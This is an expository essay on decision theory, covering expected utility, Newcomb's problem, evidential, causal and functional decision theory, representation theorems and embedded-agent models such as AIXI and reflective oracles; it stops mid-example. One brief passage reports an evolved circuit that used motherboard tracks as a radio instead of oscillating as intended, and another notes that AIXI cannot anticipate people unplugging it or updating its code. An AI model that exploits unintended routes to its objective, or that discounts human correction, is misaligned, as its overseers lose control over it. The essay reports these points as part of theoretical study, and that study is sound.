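# Whether decision theory can be formalised: the missing mathematical statement of "this action increases this utility function"

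## The statement to be formalised, and what the axioms of expected utility settle

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its actions will lead to. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The orthodox answer, expected utility theory, is that the agent should take the action whose consequences are best on average by the agent's own standards. Frank Ramsey sketched a mathematical basis for this answer in 1926, and later writers proved theorems about exactly which patterns of preference fit it.

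The theory still has no agreed definition of what would happen if an agent took a given action. Calculating an action's expected utility requires one, because the agent takes only one of the actions open to it. People talk easily about "what would happen if" in everyday speech, but the rival mathematical definitions give different answers in some cases and no answer in others. Until one is generally accepted, the utility function in "this action increases this utility function" is a mathematical object, but "increases" has no agreed mathematical meaning.

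### Utility, probability and expectation

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. If the result of every action is certain, any numbers in the right order will do. If results depend on chance, the gaps between the numbers matter too. To show how to measure them, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We find the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. It gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. Both sets of numbers describe her preferences equally well, because the zero and the unit are a free choice, as they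 are for temperature. No outcome therefore has an absolute utility, and comparing one person's 4 with another's has no meaning without further assumptions.

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing has a utility of 10 for her, failing has a utility of 0, and studying lowers her utility by 2 whether or not she passes. She puts her chance of passing at 0.8 if she studies and 0.3 if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6, and not studying has 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, so she should study.

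The two chances in this example look like conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is P(A and B) divided by P(A), and it exists only when P(A) is above zero. If 50 students in 100 study, and 40 of those 50 pass, the probability of a pass given study is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Conditional probability measures how strongly one fact indicates another, and it works in both directions, so a pass is also evidence of study. The student wanted to know what her studying would bring about, which sounds like a different question, but with an ordinary exam the two questions happen to have the same numerical answer.

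### The formula with the decision hypothetical

A notation that leaves the matter open is useful here. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, adapt one from a 1978 paper by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. With the symbols slightly simplified, the expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes o, and U is the utility function. The expression a ↪ o is the decision hypothetical, "if the agent took action a, outcome o would follow", and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of o in the hypothetical scenario in which the agent takes a. (The full version also includes a record of what the agent has observed so far.) The sum and the function U are ordinary mathematics. The hooked arrow is a placeholder. Arbital's *Expected utility formalism*, a short reference page, likewise singles out the form and derivation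 of the probabilities that link actions to consequences as a key issue.

Any definition of the arrow must at least make the weights P(a ↪ o) for each action add up to 1, or the sum is not an average. The most literal reading, on which P(a ↪ o) is the probability that a conditional sentence is true, can fail this requirement. Robert Stalnaker proposed calculating expected utility from such probabilities in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper developed the proposal. But suppose the action is tossing a coin, and nobody tosses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* points out that "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" may both be false, in which case their probabilities don't add up to 1. One way to avoid this is to use the probability of heads on the supposition that someone tosses the coin, rather than the probability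 that a conditional sentence is true, but that supposition still needs a definition.

### Increase relative to what

The statement "a increases U" is relative to a baseline b, and means that EU(a) is greater than EU(b). The formula gives only one side of this comparison. A positive expected utility does not show an increase, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. On the traveller's second scale, even Amsterdam, her worst destination, has a utility of 1. The comparison therefore involves at least two sets of hypotheticals, one for a and one for b. The agent will do at most one of the two, so at least one side of the comparison describes something that never happens and cannot be observed. If the student studies and passes, the exam result does not show whether she would have passed anyway.

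Subtracting the same baseline from every action's expected utility leaves their order unchanged, so an agent can choose the action with the highest expected utility without settling on a baseline. But how much a single action increases expected utility depends on the baseline. Studying raises the student's expected utility by 3 compared with not studying. Another natural baseline is the utility she expected before she made up her mind. If she thought she was equally likely to study or not, that baseline was 4.5, and studying raises expected utility by 1.5. If she was already sure she would study, the baseline was 6, and studying doesn't increase it.

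This last result is a known problem for the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce, 1999) discusses critics who noticed that, in Jeffrey's theory, an action the agent is certain to take has exactly the same value as the status quo. If the baseline is built on the agent's own forecast, the increase therefore becomes zero as soon as the agent has decided. Comparing the action with a definite alternative avoids this, but it requires a well-defined value for an action that the agent may be certain not to take. Someone also has to choose the alternative, because nothing in the formula marks any action as neutral, even "doing nothing".

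### Newcomb's problem

How one reads the arrow hardly matters for the student's exam, but it does matter in a standard example that comes from the physicist William Newcomb and that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque box that holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases has already forecast her choice and gone. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Suppose the agent cares only about money, so dollars can serve as utilities.

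| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose she reads the arrow as conditional probability. Given that she takes one box, the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.99, so the expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Given that she takes both, that probability is 0.01, so the expected utility is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected utility, and still would with a much less accurate predictor. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works the problem with 95% accuracy and gets 950,000 against 51,000. The two options have equal expected utility only when the accuracy falls to 50.05%.

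Now suppose she reads the arrow as the effect of her action. The contents of the box are already settled, so the probability p that the box is full is the same whichever action she imagines. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000 × p. Taking both is worth 1,001,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p), which comes to 1,000,000 × p + 1,000, so taking both is better by 1,000 whatever p is.

Two agents who do these two sums can have the same utilities and agree about everything in the story, including the predictor and how the money got into the box. They differ only in what they put in place of ↪. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the conditional-probability reading, and causal decision theory (CDT) uses the reading on which everything the action does not cause stays fixed. Gibbard and Harper treated the two readings as giving different quantities that one agent can compute for the same action. The action's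 "value" is how welcome the news of it would be, and its "utility" is how effective it is in getting the agent what she wants. They argued that an agent should go by effectiveness.

Philosophers have disagreed about the problem for more than fifty years. People who would take one box point out that those who do so nearly always leave with a million. People who would take both also have a good argument. Schwarz imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty. The agent therefore knows the advice without hearing it, and it seems odd to act against what she knows a well-informed friend would advise. People also disagree about whether the problem is a fair test of rationality.

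Yudkowsky and Soares defend another reading, functional decision theory (FDT), on which the agent supposes a change in what her decision procedure outputs, wherever that procedure is run or predicted. In Newcomb's problem this change also affects the predictor's forecast, so the sums are again 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. EDT and FDT reach these numbers for different reasons, so agreement on a verdict is weak evidence that two people mean the same thing by the arrow.

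### What the representation theorems assume

Expected utility theory has an unusually strong mathematical foundation in its representation theorems, where one might hope to find the missing definition. A representation theorem proves that any agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, chooses as if she were maximising expected utility for some utility function. The main theorems differ in how they link actions to outcomes.

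John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published theirs in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
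- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then putting B in A's place inside a larger lottery never makes the larger lottery worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as she does. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

The axioms have critics. The usual defence of transitivity is that someone who violates it can end up paying for a series of trades that returns her to where she started. Independence is harder to defend. The economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known problem case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. Many people prefer 2,400 dollars for certain to a lottery that pays 2,500 on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. If both options stop paying the 2,400 dollars on those 66 tickets, many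 of the same people switch to the riskier option. The switch violates independence, but many who make it see nothing wrong with it on reflection.

The gap in the formula remains even for someone who accepts all four axioms. As Mongin and Pivato (2018) note, von Neumann and Morgenstern treat the probabilities as part of each option's description. In Newcomb's problem the options are "take one box" and "take both", and the dispute is about which lottery belongs to each. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms knows how she ranks a 99% chance of a million against every other lottery, but she may not know whether taking one box gives her that lottery.

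Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 does not take probabilities as given. Savage divides the world into states, which the agent does not control, and outcomes, which she cares about. An act is a function f that assigns an outcome f(s) to every state s, and its expected utility is Σ P(s) · U(f(s)). Savage derives both a utility function and a unique probability function from preferences that satisfy his axioms. However, the act does not appear in P(s), so the theorem requires each state to have the same probability whatever the agent does.

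The student's exam shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose she takes "pass" and "fail" as her states.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | −2 |
| Do not study | 10 | 0 |

Not studying is better by 2 in both columns, so decision theorists say that it dominates studying. The student should clearly still study, because studying raises the probability of the left-hand column from 0.3 to 0.8 and, by the earlier calculation, has an expected utility of 6, against 3 for not studying. Newcomb's table has the same structure, with the bottom row better in every column. Nearly everyone rejects the dominance argument against studying, but opinion is divided on the dominance argument for taking both boxes.

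She can repair the table by choosing better states. The new states are "would pass either way", with probability 0.3, "would pass only by studying", with probability 0.5, and "would fail either way", with probability 0.2. Studying now yields 8, 8 and −2, and not studying yields 10, 0 and 0. The expected utilities are 6 and 3 again, and no row dominates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same repair for a smoker deciding whether to quit, whose states should specify how her body is disposed to react to smoking, not how long she will live. But "would pass only by studying" is a pair of decision hypotheticals. Savage's theorem gives the right answer once somebody has written the hypotheticals into the states, but it doesn't show how to find out which of them are true.

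It is also not obvious what it means for states not to depend on acts. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes the two older theories by how they answer this: EDT requires that the act be no evidence about the state, while CDT requires that the act have no causal influence on it. In Newcomb's problem, the states "full" and "empty" meet the causal requirement but not the evidential one, so a causal decision theorist can use the table above as it stands and an evidential decision theorist cannot.

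Gibbard later gave two conditions, which Joyce restates, for Savage's theorem to serve as a foundation for CDT. The agent must be certain, for every act and state, of everything she cares about that would come with that act in that state. She must also be certain that the states would be the same whatever she did. Both conditions are about what would happen if she acted, so she needs some reading of the arrow before she can apply them. Joyce separately objects that the theorem requires preferences over every possible function from states to outcomes, including absurd ones, such as an act that produces "passed after studying" in the state where the student would fail either way.

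Economists have also built theories that drop the independence requirement. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni, 2008) uses an agent's choices among plans that combine actions and bets to derive probabilities that vary with the action. Such a result can be used to measure how likely an agent thinks each effect is under each action, but it does not define what the agent ought to be estimating.

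Jeffrey, in 1965, abolished Savage's division altogether. In his theory acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, things that may be true or false, and the agent has both a probability and a degree of desire for each of them. The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given p:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

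The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding representation theorem. Its characteristic axiom, averaging, is that if p and q are incompatible, "p or q" is never better than both or worse than both. The theorem also needs an axiom called impartiality, of which Jeffrey wrote, "The axiom is there because we need it". The student can now use "pass" and "fail" as they stand, because the formula already weights them differently for each act. However, preferences determine much less. The same preferences can fit two probability functions that differ on which of two propositions is more likely.

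Jeffrey and Bolker's is the first of these theorems whose formula has something definite, conditional probability, in place of the arrow. The formula applies to every proposition, whether about rain or an act, and is a very natural measure of how glad the agent would be to learn that it is raining. For acts, it yields the EDT answer, which in Newcomb's problem is 990,000 for one-boxing against 11,000 for two-boxing. But Jeffrey and Bolker get that answer by treating acts as one more kind of proposition, and causal decision theorists object to that step.

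Joyce's theorem is the most general of these, and it shows most precisely where the gap is. Joyce starts with two rankings that compare X supposing C with Y supposing D, one by how likely the agent finds each and the other by how much she would like each. Given suitable axioms, a unique probability under supposition fits the likelihood ranking, and a utility function, unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, fits the preferences. The probabilities must obey three rules: for any fixed supposition they form an ordinary probability distribution, C has probability 1 supposing C, and X is at least as probable supposing C as "X and C" is with no supposition.

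These rules constrain the arrow, and in Newcomb's problem we can calculate how much. Suppose that, before deciding, the agent assigns probability 0.5 to taking one box. The probability that she takes one box and finds it full is then 0.495, and the probability that she takes one box and finds it empty is 0.005. By the third rule, the probability of a full box can be anything from 0.495 to 0.995 supposing she takes one box, and anything from 0.005 to 0.505 supposing she takes both. EDT uses 0.99 and 0.01, and CDT uses 0.5 for both. All of these values are within the permitted ranges, but the two theories rank the actions in opposite orders.

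Joyce concludes that EDT and CDT share a single theory of value and differ about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", meaning which kind of supposition an agent should use when weighing an action. Each side adds its own constraint to the likelihood ranking, and the theorem holds either way. Yudkowsky and Soares claim the same foundation for FDT and describe the epistemic perspective as a free parameter. The rest of expected utility theory can therefore stand whichever reading is right, but the reading cannot be derived from these axioms.

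### When the readings agree

The disagreement matters beyond stories about predictors, though it disappears in a large class of ordinary decisions. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, EDT, CDT and FDT give the same expected utilities whenever everything that correlates with the agent's action does so because the action causes it. The only exception is the output of the agent's own decision procedure, which correlates with the action because it produces the action. Under this condition, expectations about the outcome are the same whether one learns that the agent has acted, changes the action from outside, or changes the procedure's output.

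The exam meets the condition if studying is the only reason why those who study pass more often. Suppose instead that, whether or not they study, diligent students pass with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.3, and that the diligent students are the ones who study. The college's records would be the same, with passes for 80% of those who studied and 30% of those who did not. On the conditional-probability reading, studying still has the higher expected utility, 6 against 3. On the causal reading, the student's temperament is fixed, so studying does not improve her chance of passing, and not studying is better by 2. She cannot tell from the records alone which situation she is in. A common cause like temperament can make the condition fail. So can prediction, even in cases less exotic than Newcomb's boxes, if someone decides how to treat an agent by forecasting what the agent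 will do.

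## What counts as the agent and its possible actions

An agent that uses the formula computes EU(a) for each possible action a and takes the action with the highest value. Mathematicians call this step argmax, short for "the argument that gives the maximum". It requires a list of actions, a boundary that determines what counts as the agent's output, and a function that gives a result for each possible output, including outputs the agent never produces.

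*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, a program that turns any sequence of button presses into a sequence of images. There is a clear answer to what would have happened if he had pressed a different button, because anyone can run the program again with that press. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning she is part of the world she is trying to improve, made of the same material and smaller than it. Her action is a fact about that world and not an input to it, so nobody can work out what a different action would have done by running the world again with a different input.

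### What a deterministic program could have done

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure will take exactly one action, which raises the question of which actions it "could" have taken. They think this may be hard to answer, and they set it aside to study how to evaluate the actions once the list is given.

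An agent's options could be defined in several ways, which give different answers. Suppose a program reads the prices at two shops, A and B, and prints the name of the cheaper one. Today it prints "A". If its options are all the strings it is physically possible to print, they include every poem ever written. If they are the strings that some line of its code prints, a programmer can give it a new option by adding a line that never runs. If they are the outputs it would produce at other prices, they are "A" and "B", which seems right, but this definition relies on what would happen in conditions that do not hold.

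*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) develops a test of this last kind for agents with beliefs and desires. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she wants, but whether a hiker turns left or right at a junction depends on what she believes and wants. Schwarz counts a decision as available to an agent if some variation in her beliefs and desires would lead to it, and an act as one she can perform if some available decision would bring it about. Determinism doesn't rule out having several options in this sense, but a program that always answers "Low" has only one. Both definitions use "would", so the list of options already depends on hypotheticals about the agent, before she considers what any option would lead to.

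### Movements, intentions and propositions

Even if we know what an agent can do, we still have to choose how to describe her options. In one of Schwarz's examples, the agent sees a berry that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. Suppose she thinks the chance of a tutsan berry is 0.3, and her utilities are 1 for eating a blueberry, −100 for poisoning and 0 for walking away. The option "eat a berry from this bush" has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−100) = −29.3, so she should walk away. The option "eat a blueberry" has an expected utility of 1, because supposing that she eats a blueberry rules out the poison. EDT and CDT both give these values. If the berry is a blueberry, both phrases correctly describe the same act, but only the first is a suitable option.

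Bodily movements have the same defect. If raising my arm is an option, a fear of paralysis becomes a reason to raise it, because supposing that I raise it rules out my being paralysed. Jordan Howard Sobel, Paul Weirich, Joyce and Brian Hedden have proposed versions of the view that options are inner events, such as deciding or trying to raise an arm. These seem to be under the agent's control even if her muscles fail.

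Schwarz replies with an example from Jeffrey. An experienced marksman adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle, and in doing so selects one of thousands of slightly different postures. "I decide to shoot at the target" fits all of them. A decision to set his joints at certain exact angles would fit only one, but he is unaware of making such a decision. An option should be weak enough for the agent to become certain of it just by choosing, and strong enough to exclude everything else the agent could have chosen. Schwarz doubts that any ordinary proposition meets both demands in a case like this.

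Jeffrey also suggested that an option might be a set of probabilities. A robot on a floor that may be slippery may have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2, but it does not have the option of simply moving left. If it learns that the floor is probably wet, the probabilities may change to 0.5 and 0.5. Jeffrey's suggestion doesn't include a way for the robot to work out these numbers.

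Schwarz's solution is to invent new objects for the agent to deliberate about. Each of the agent's control states, such as a motor command, gets a label X*. The label doesn't describe anything, but the agent can assign probabilities to it. A robot can learn from experience that it moves left 90% of the time when it chooses X*. After choosing X*, it is certain of X* but need not be certain of anything about its wheels or the floor.

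This meets the conflicting demands, but Schwarz restricts decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions. Suppose a hiker suspects that a demon will strike her down if he detects that she is about to decide to turn left. The demon would prevent the decision, so the probability that he strikes, given that she decides to turn left, is 0. The threat should count against turning left, but the calculation omits it. Schwarz acknowledges that this case is worrying. The labels are separate from the world the agent reasons about, but the demon is part of that world and interferes with her choice of label.

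### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI, published in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns about an unknown environment and collects as much reward as possible. At step k it chooses the action

aₖ := argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The terms are easiest to read from the right.

- q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so simple environments count for more.
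- U is a universal computer that runs q with the agent's actions a₁…aₘ as input. The last sum runs over every program that, given those actions, outputs exactly the observations o₁…oₘ and rewards r₁…rₘ.
- The square brackets contain the total reward from the present step k to the final step m.
- The alternating Σ and max signs stand for planning. At each future step AIXI takes a weighted sum over what it might observe and assumes that it will then pick the best next action.

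Suppose one step is left and only two programs fit the history so far. A 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for pressing a button and 0 for not pressing it, and a 12-bit program does the reverse. Pressing scores 2⁻¹⁰ and not pressing scores 2⁻¹², so AIXI presses the button. The formula thus gives the hooked arrow a definite meaning, which is to run the same programs with a different action as input.

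The expression U(q, a₁…aₘ) allows this reading because it separates the agent from the environment. The actions go into q from outside, and the argmax that selects them is not a computation within q. A program q could output pictures of someone unplugging AIXI's computer, but the formula would still supply the next action. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that AIXI cannot, even in principle, predict that people will update its source code.

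AIXI does reasonably well in all computable environments, under some assumptions. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, because it relies on a sum over all programs, which no program can work out when some of them run forever without producing anything. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than its environment. AIXI therefore has no hypothesis for a world that contains a second AIXI. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the usual theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth no longer applies in such a world.

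### The agent that overheats

AIXI and the usual causal models both treat an action as a single variable that one can set to any value. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that this always works. Their example is an agent that might overheat, in an environment where some actions take more computation than others.

Suppose a machine can answer "A" after a second of computing, for a reward of 6, or "B" after an hour, for a reward of 10. An hour of computing does damage worth 8 to the machine, so "B" is worth 2 overall. If the model has one variable for the answer and we set it to "B" from outside, the hour of computing doesn't happen in the model, and "B" appears to be worth 10.

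The damage depends on how the machine arrives at its answer, which the variable leaves out. An engineer could list the damage as an effect of answering "B", but the heat comes before the answer, and a machine that guessed "B" in a second would stay cool. Comparing "A" with "B" also takes computation. Soares and Fallenstein think it plausible that causal graphs can represent such problems, but not obvious how.

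They also mention an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillating circuit. Instead, it used the tracks on its motherboard as a radio to pick up oscillations from nearby computers. A model that drew the machine's boundary around the intended circuit would have missed how the device worked.

### Scoring the agent from its designer's position

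Orseau and Ring put the agent inside the world in two stages. First they place its code and memory in the environment, which can rewrite both, while an unlimited outside computer still runs the code. Then they remove the outside computer and let the environment do the agent's computing as well. The best agent is now

π* = argmax_{π₁} V(π₁), where π₁ is at most l bits long

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ_{πₜ} ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

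Here πₜ is the state of the agent's code and memory at time t, and ρ is the probability that the world turns the earlier states into this one. The utility function u scores the history so far, and γₜ is the weight given to time t. An accurate ρ automatically accounts for overheating, because it includes the effects of the machine's computing on the machine itself.

AIXI's formula has a max for every future step, but this formula has a single argmax, over the program the designers write at the start. It gives the agent no options after that. Orseau and Ring accept this, and write that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise "genuine choice". But the programmers are also part of the world, and the boundary between agent and world doesn't last, since after the first step πₜ may only pick out whatever part of the world the utility function scores.

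The paper's main result is this definition. The paper also argues that no agent does as well as all others in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards every agent except that one. The definition does not specify ρ, and Orseau and Ring say that we "greatly lack insight" into it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the framework has no equation for computing ρ, because it assumes nothing about what agents observe. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful account of intelligence.

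The definition also leaves open how the winning program should reason. Orseau and Ring note that an embedded agent affects the world just by calculating the consequences of its actions, so the calculation refers to itself. They avoid this problem by scoring every program from outside and picking the best. An agent inside the world can't avoid it so easily. According to *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein and Soares found that some naive logical agents in this setting can put off an important task forever.

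### Reflective oracles

If two agents each try to predict the other, each has to predict a prediction of itself. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano addressed this regress in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers whether a program that consults the same oracle has a probability greater than p of outputting 1.

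A program that queries an oracle about its own output and then does the opposite could create a contradiction. Suppose it queries whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer is false. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the query. If it returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the true probability is exactly 0.5 and the random answer is permitted without contradiction.

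Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that such oracles exist. They also showed that programs with access to one can carry out a version of CDT, and used this to connect the oracles with Nash equilibria, in which each player does as well as possible given what the others do. Later work gave AIXI a reflective oracle, so its hypotheses include worlds containing other agents of the same type. In 2016, Jan Leike and colleagues proved that a computer can approximate at least one reflective oracle by a series of guesses that eventually settle, although there may be no way to tell when they have.

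Wyeth and Hutter consider this reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embedded agency. They think its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it does not model an agent that overheats or runs short of memory. Reflective AIXI also still chooses from a given set of actions and treats the rest of the world as a function of its choice.

### Agents that predict themselves

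Elliot Catt and colleagues (2023) designed a variant of AIXI called Self-AIXI that is uncertain about its own policy, the rule for which action it takes after each possible history. It predicts its future behaviour from its past behaviour and picks the action that looks best on that prediction. They proved that it comes to behave like AIXI if, among other assumptions, its real policy is one it considers possible. They did not show how to satisfy this assumption, but work from 2025 does so with reflective oracles. Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about its environment, however, so it still does not model itself as part of the world.

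Wyeth and Hutter study a version with a single set of beliefs, which they call joint AIXI. It predicts the whole sequence of actions and observations as if one process had generated both. An action is then evidence about which process that is, so joint AIXI follows a kind of EDT. They prove that this can go wrong even in an environment that just repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the observed repetitions falls towards zero. The theorem assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever pick such a sequence itself. If its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, it does learn every deterministic environment, but whether it also learns random ones is an open question.

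*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) derives a stronger guarantee for a predictor with a reflective oracle. The predictor learns patterns that cover only part of a sequence, even if no program could generate the other bits. For example, it can learn that every even bit repeats the bit before it. It also learns such patterns when they are random. This result is about prediction, so it doesn't settle how an agent should use the forecasts.

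Meulemans and colleagues give a rule for choice. Their agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each describing both the agent's behaviour and everything else. Suppose two universes are equally likely. In one, the agent presses a button with probability 0.9 and receives a reward of 1 whatever she does. In the other, she presses it with probability 0.1 and receives nothing. If she treats her press as evidence, the expected reward is 0.9 given that she presses and 0.1 given that she does not. If she updates her beliefs only on what she observes, and not on her own actions, the expected reward is 0.5 either way.

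Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version, partly because it allows new ways to reach cooperation and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities. They leave out FDT because it is hard to formalise in their framework. Because the evidential version relies on conditional probabilities, they assume that the agent gives every history and every action a probability above zero.

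They prove that, if the agents' beliefs give some weight to the true universe, the agents approach an equilibrium in which each policy is nearly the best response to that agent's own beliefs. They also prove that suitable beliefs exist, using either a reflective oracle or a new construction. However, the model assumes a finite set of actions and a fixed alternation of actions and observations. The agent predicts her own behaviour as part of the universe, but the calculation of her best policy deletes that prediction and tries every policy in its place.

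### The agent-shaped hole

Demski and Garrabrant write a toy universe as a short program that calls another program, the agent A, and returns 10 if A outputs 10 and 5 if A outputs 5. The universe program leaves A unspecified, but it already fixes which part of the world is A and where A's output enters. We can therefore look at the universe from outside, substitute different programs for A and see which does best. Emmy has only a world that already contains her, so she would have to work out which part of it is her and where her output enters before she could reason this way.

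The position of the hole can also determine the answer. Suppose an engineer supplies the program that will play Newcomb's problem. If she installs it before the predictor examines it, her choice affects the forecast, so a program that takes one box is better. If she replaces the program after the forecast, one that takes both boxes is better. Soares and Fallenstein draw the same contrast for an agent that will play against its own copy, depending on whether the programmer writes the code before or after the copying. The engineer's two problems have definite answers because they specify what she is replacing and when. The original problem doesn't specify this for the agent, and the rival readings of the arrow specify it differently.

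## Reading "if I act" as conditional probability

Evidential decision theory does not need a hole in the world where the agent's output goes, because it treats her action as one more fact to reason from. Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as

EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what she has observed, and V is the utility of the outcome. The expression E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a) is the expected utility over only the cases where she observes x and takes action a.

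EDT needs only the agent's probabilities and utilities. CDT also needs a map of what causes what, and FDT needs an account of what depends on the output of a decision procedure. With a large enough table of past cases, anyone could apply EDT by counting.

Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) rejects evidential decision theory but explains its appeal well. An agent who wants to know how much utility she would get from an act A is only interested in worlds where she does A. The probability of any fact K in those worlds is P(K | A), whether or not the act influences K.

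### Actions with probability zero

Suppose an agent can take either a 1-dollar bill or a 100-dollar bill, and she is certain that she will take the 1 dollar, so her probability of taking the 100 dollars is 0. To find the expected utility of taking the 100 dollars, she has to divide the probability-weighted utility of the cases in which she takes it by the probability of those cases. Both are 0, and 0/0 is undefined. Jeffrey's representation theorem doesn't help. As *Bringing philosophy and IP into conversation* (Konek, 2024) presents it, the value of a proposition A is a ratio with P(A) as the denominator.

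Accurate knowledge alone can put an agent in this position. Soares and Fallenstein point out that in a deterministic world, a sufficiently accurate description gives probability zero to every action except the one the agent will take. An EDT agent with perfect knowledge of herself and her surroundings could therefore evaluate only that action.

Yudkowsky and Soares add the convention that the agent does not consider actions with probability 0. Their formula then always has an answer, but an agent who is certain she will take 1 dollar has no other action to consider, so she takes it. She followed the rule correctly and her prediction was true, but she could have had 99 dollars more. With this convention, EDT approves whatever the agent is already sure she will do.

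Another repair is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, prefers this approach, which lets P(O | A) exist even if P(A) is zero or undefined. This is reasonable, since an event with probability zero may still be possible. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives the example of a fair coin tossed forever. The share of heads converges to one half with probability 1, but it could fail to.

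If conditional probability is basic, the agent can assign a value to taking the 100-dollar bill, but the theory puts almost no limits on that value. Probabilities must satisfy P(O and A) = P(O | A) × P(A). If P(A) is 0, this becomes 0 = P(O | A) × 0, which is true for any value of P(O | A). The agent can consistently believe that if she takes the bill she will certainly be 100 dollars richer, or that it will certainly explode. To choose between these beliefs, she needs an opinion about what would happen if she took the bill, which is what the conditional probability was supposed to define.

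### The cosmic ray

The remaining repair is to ensure that the agent is never certain what she will do. Designers could make her act at random now and then, or she could allow for the chance that an accident makes her do something unexpected. Every action then has a probability above zero, so its expected utility is well defined.

Yudkowsky and Soares show with a simple example that this value can still be a bad guide. The agent again chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise do. If she learns that this has happened, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

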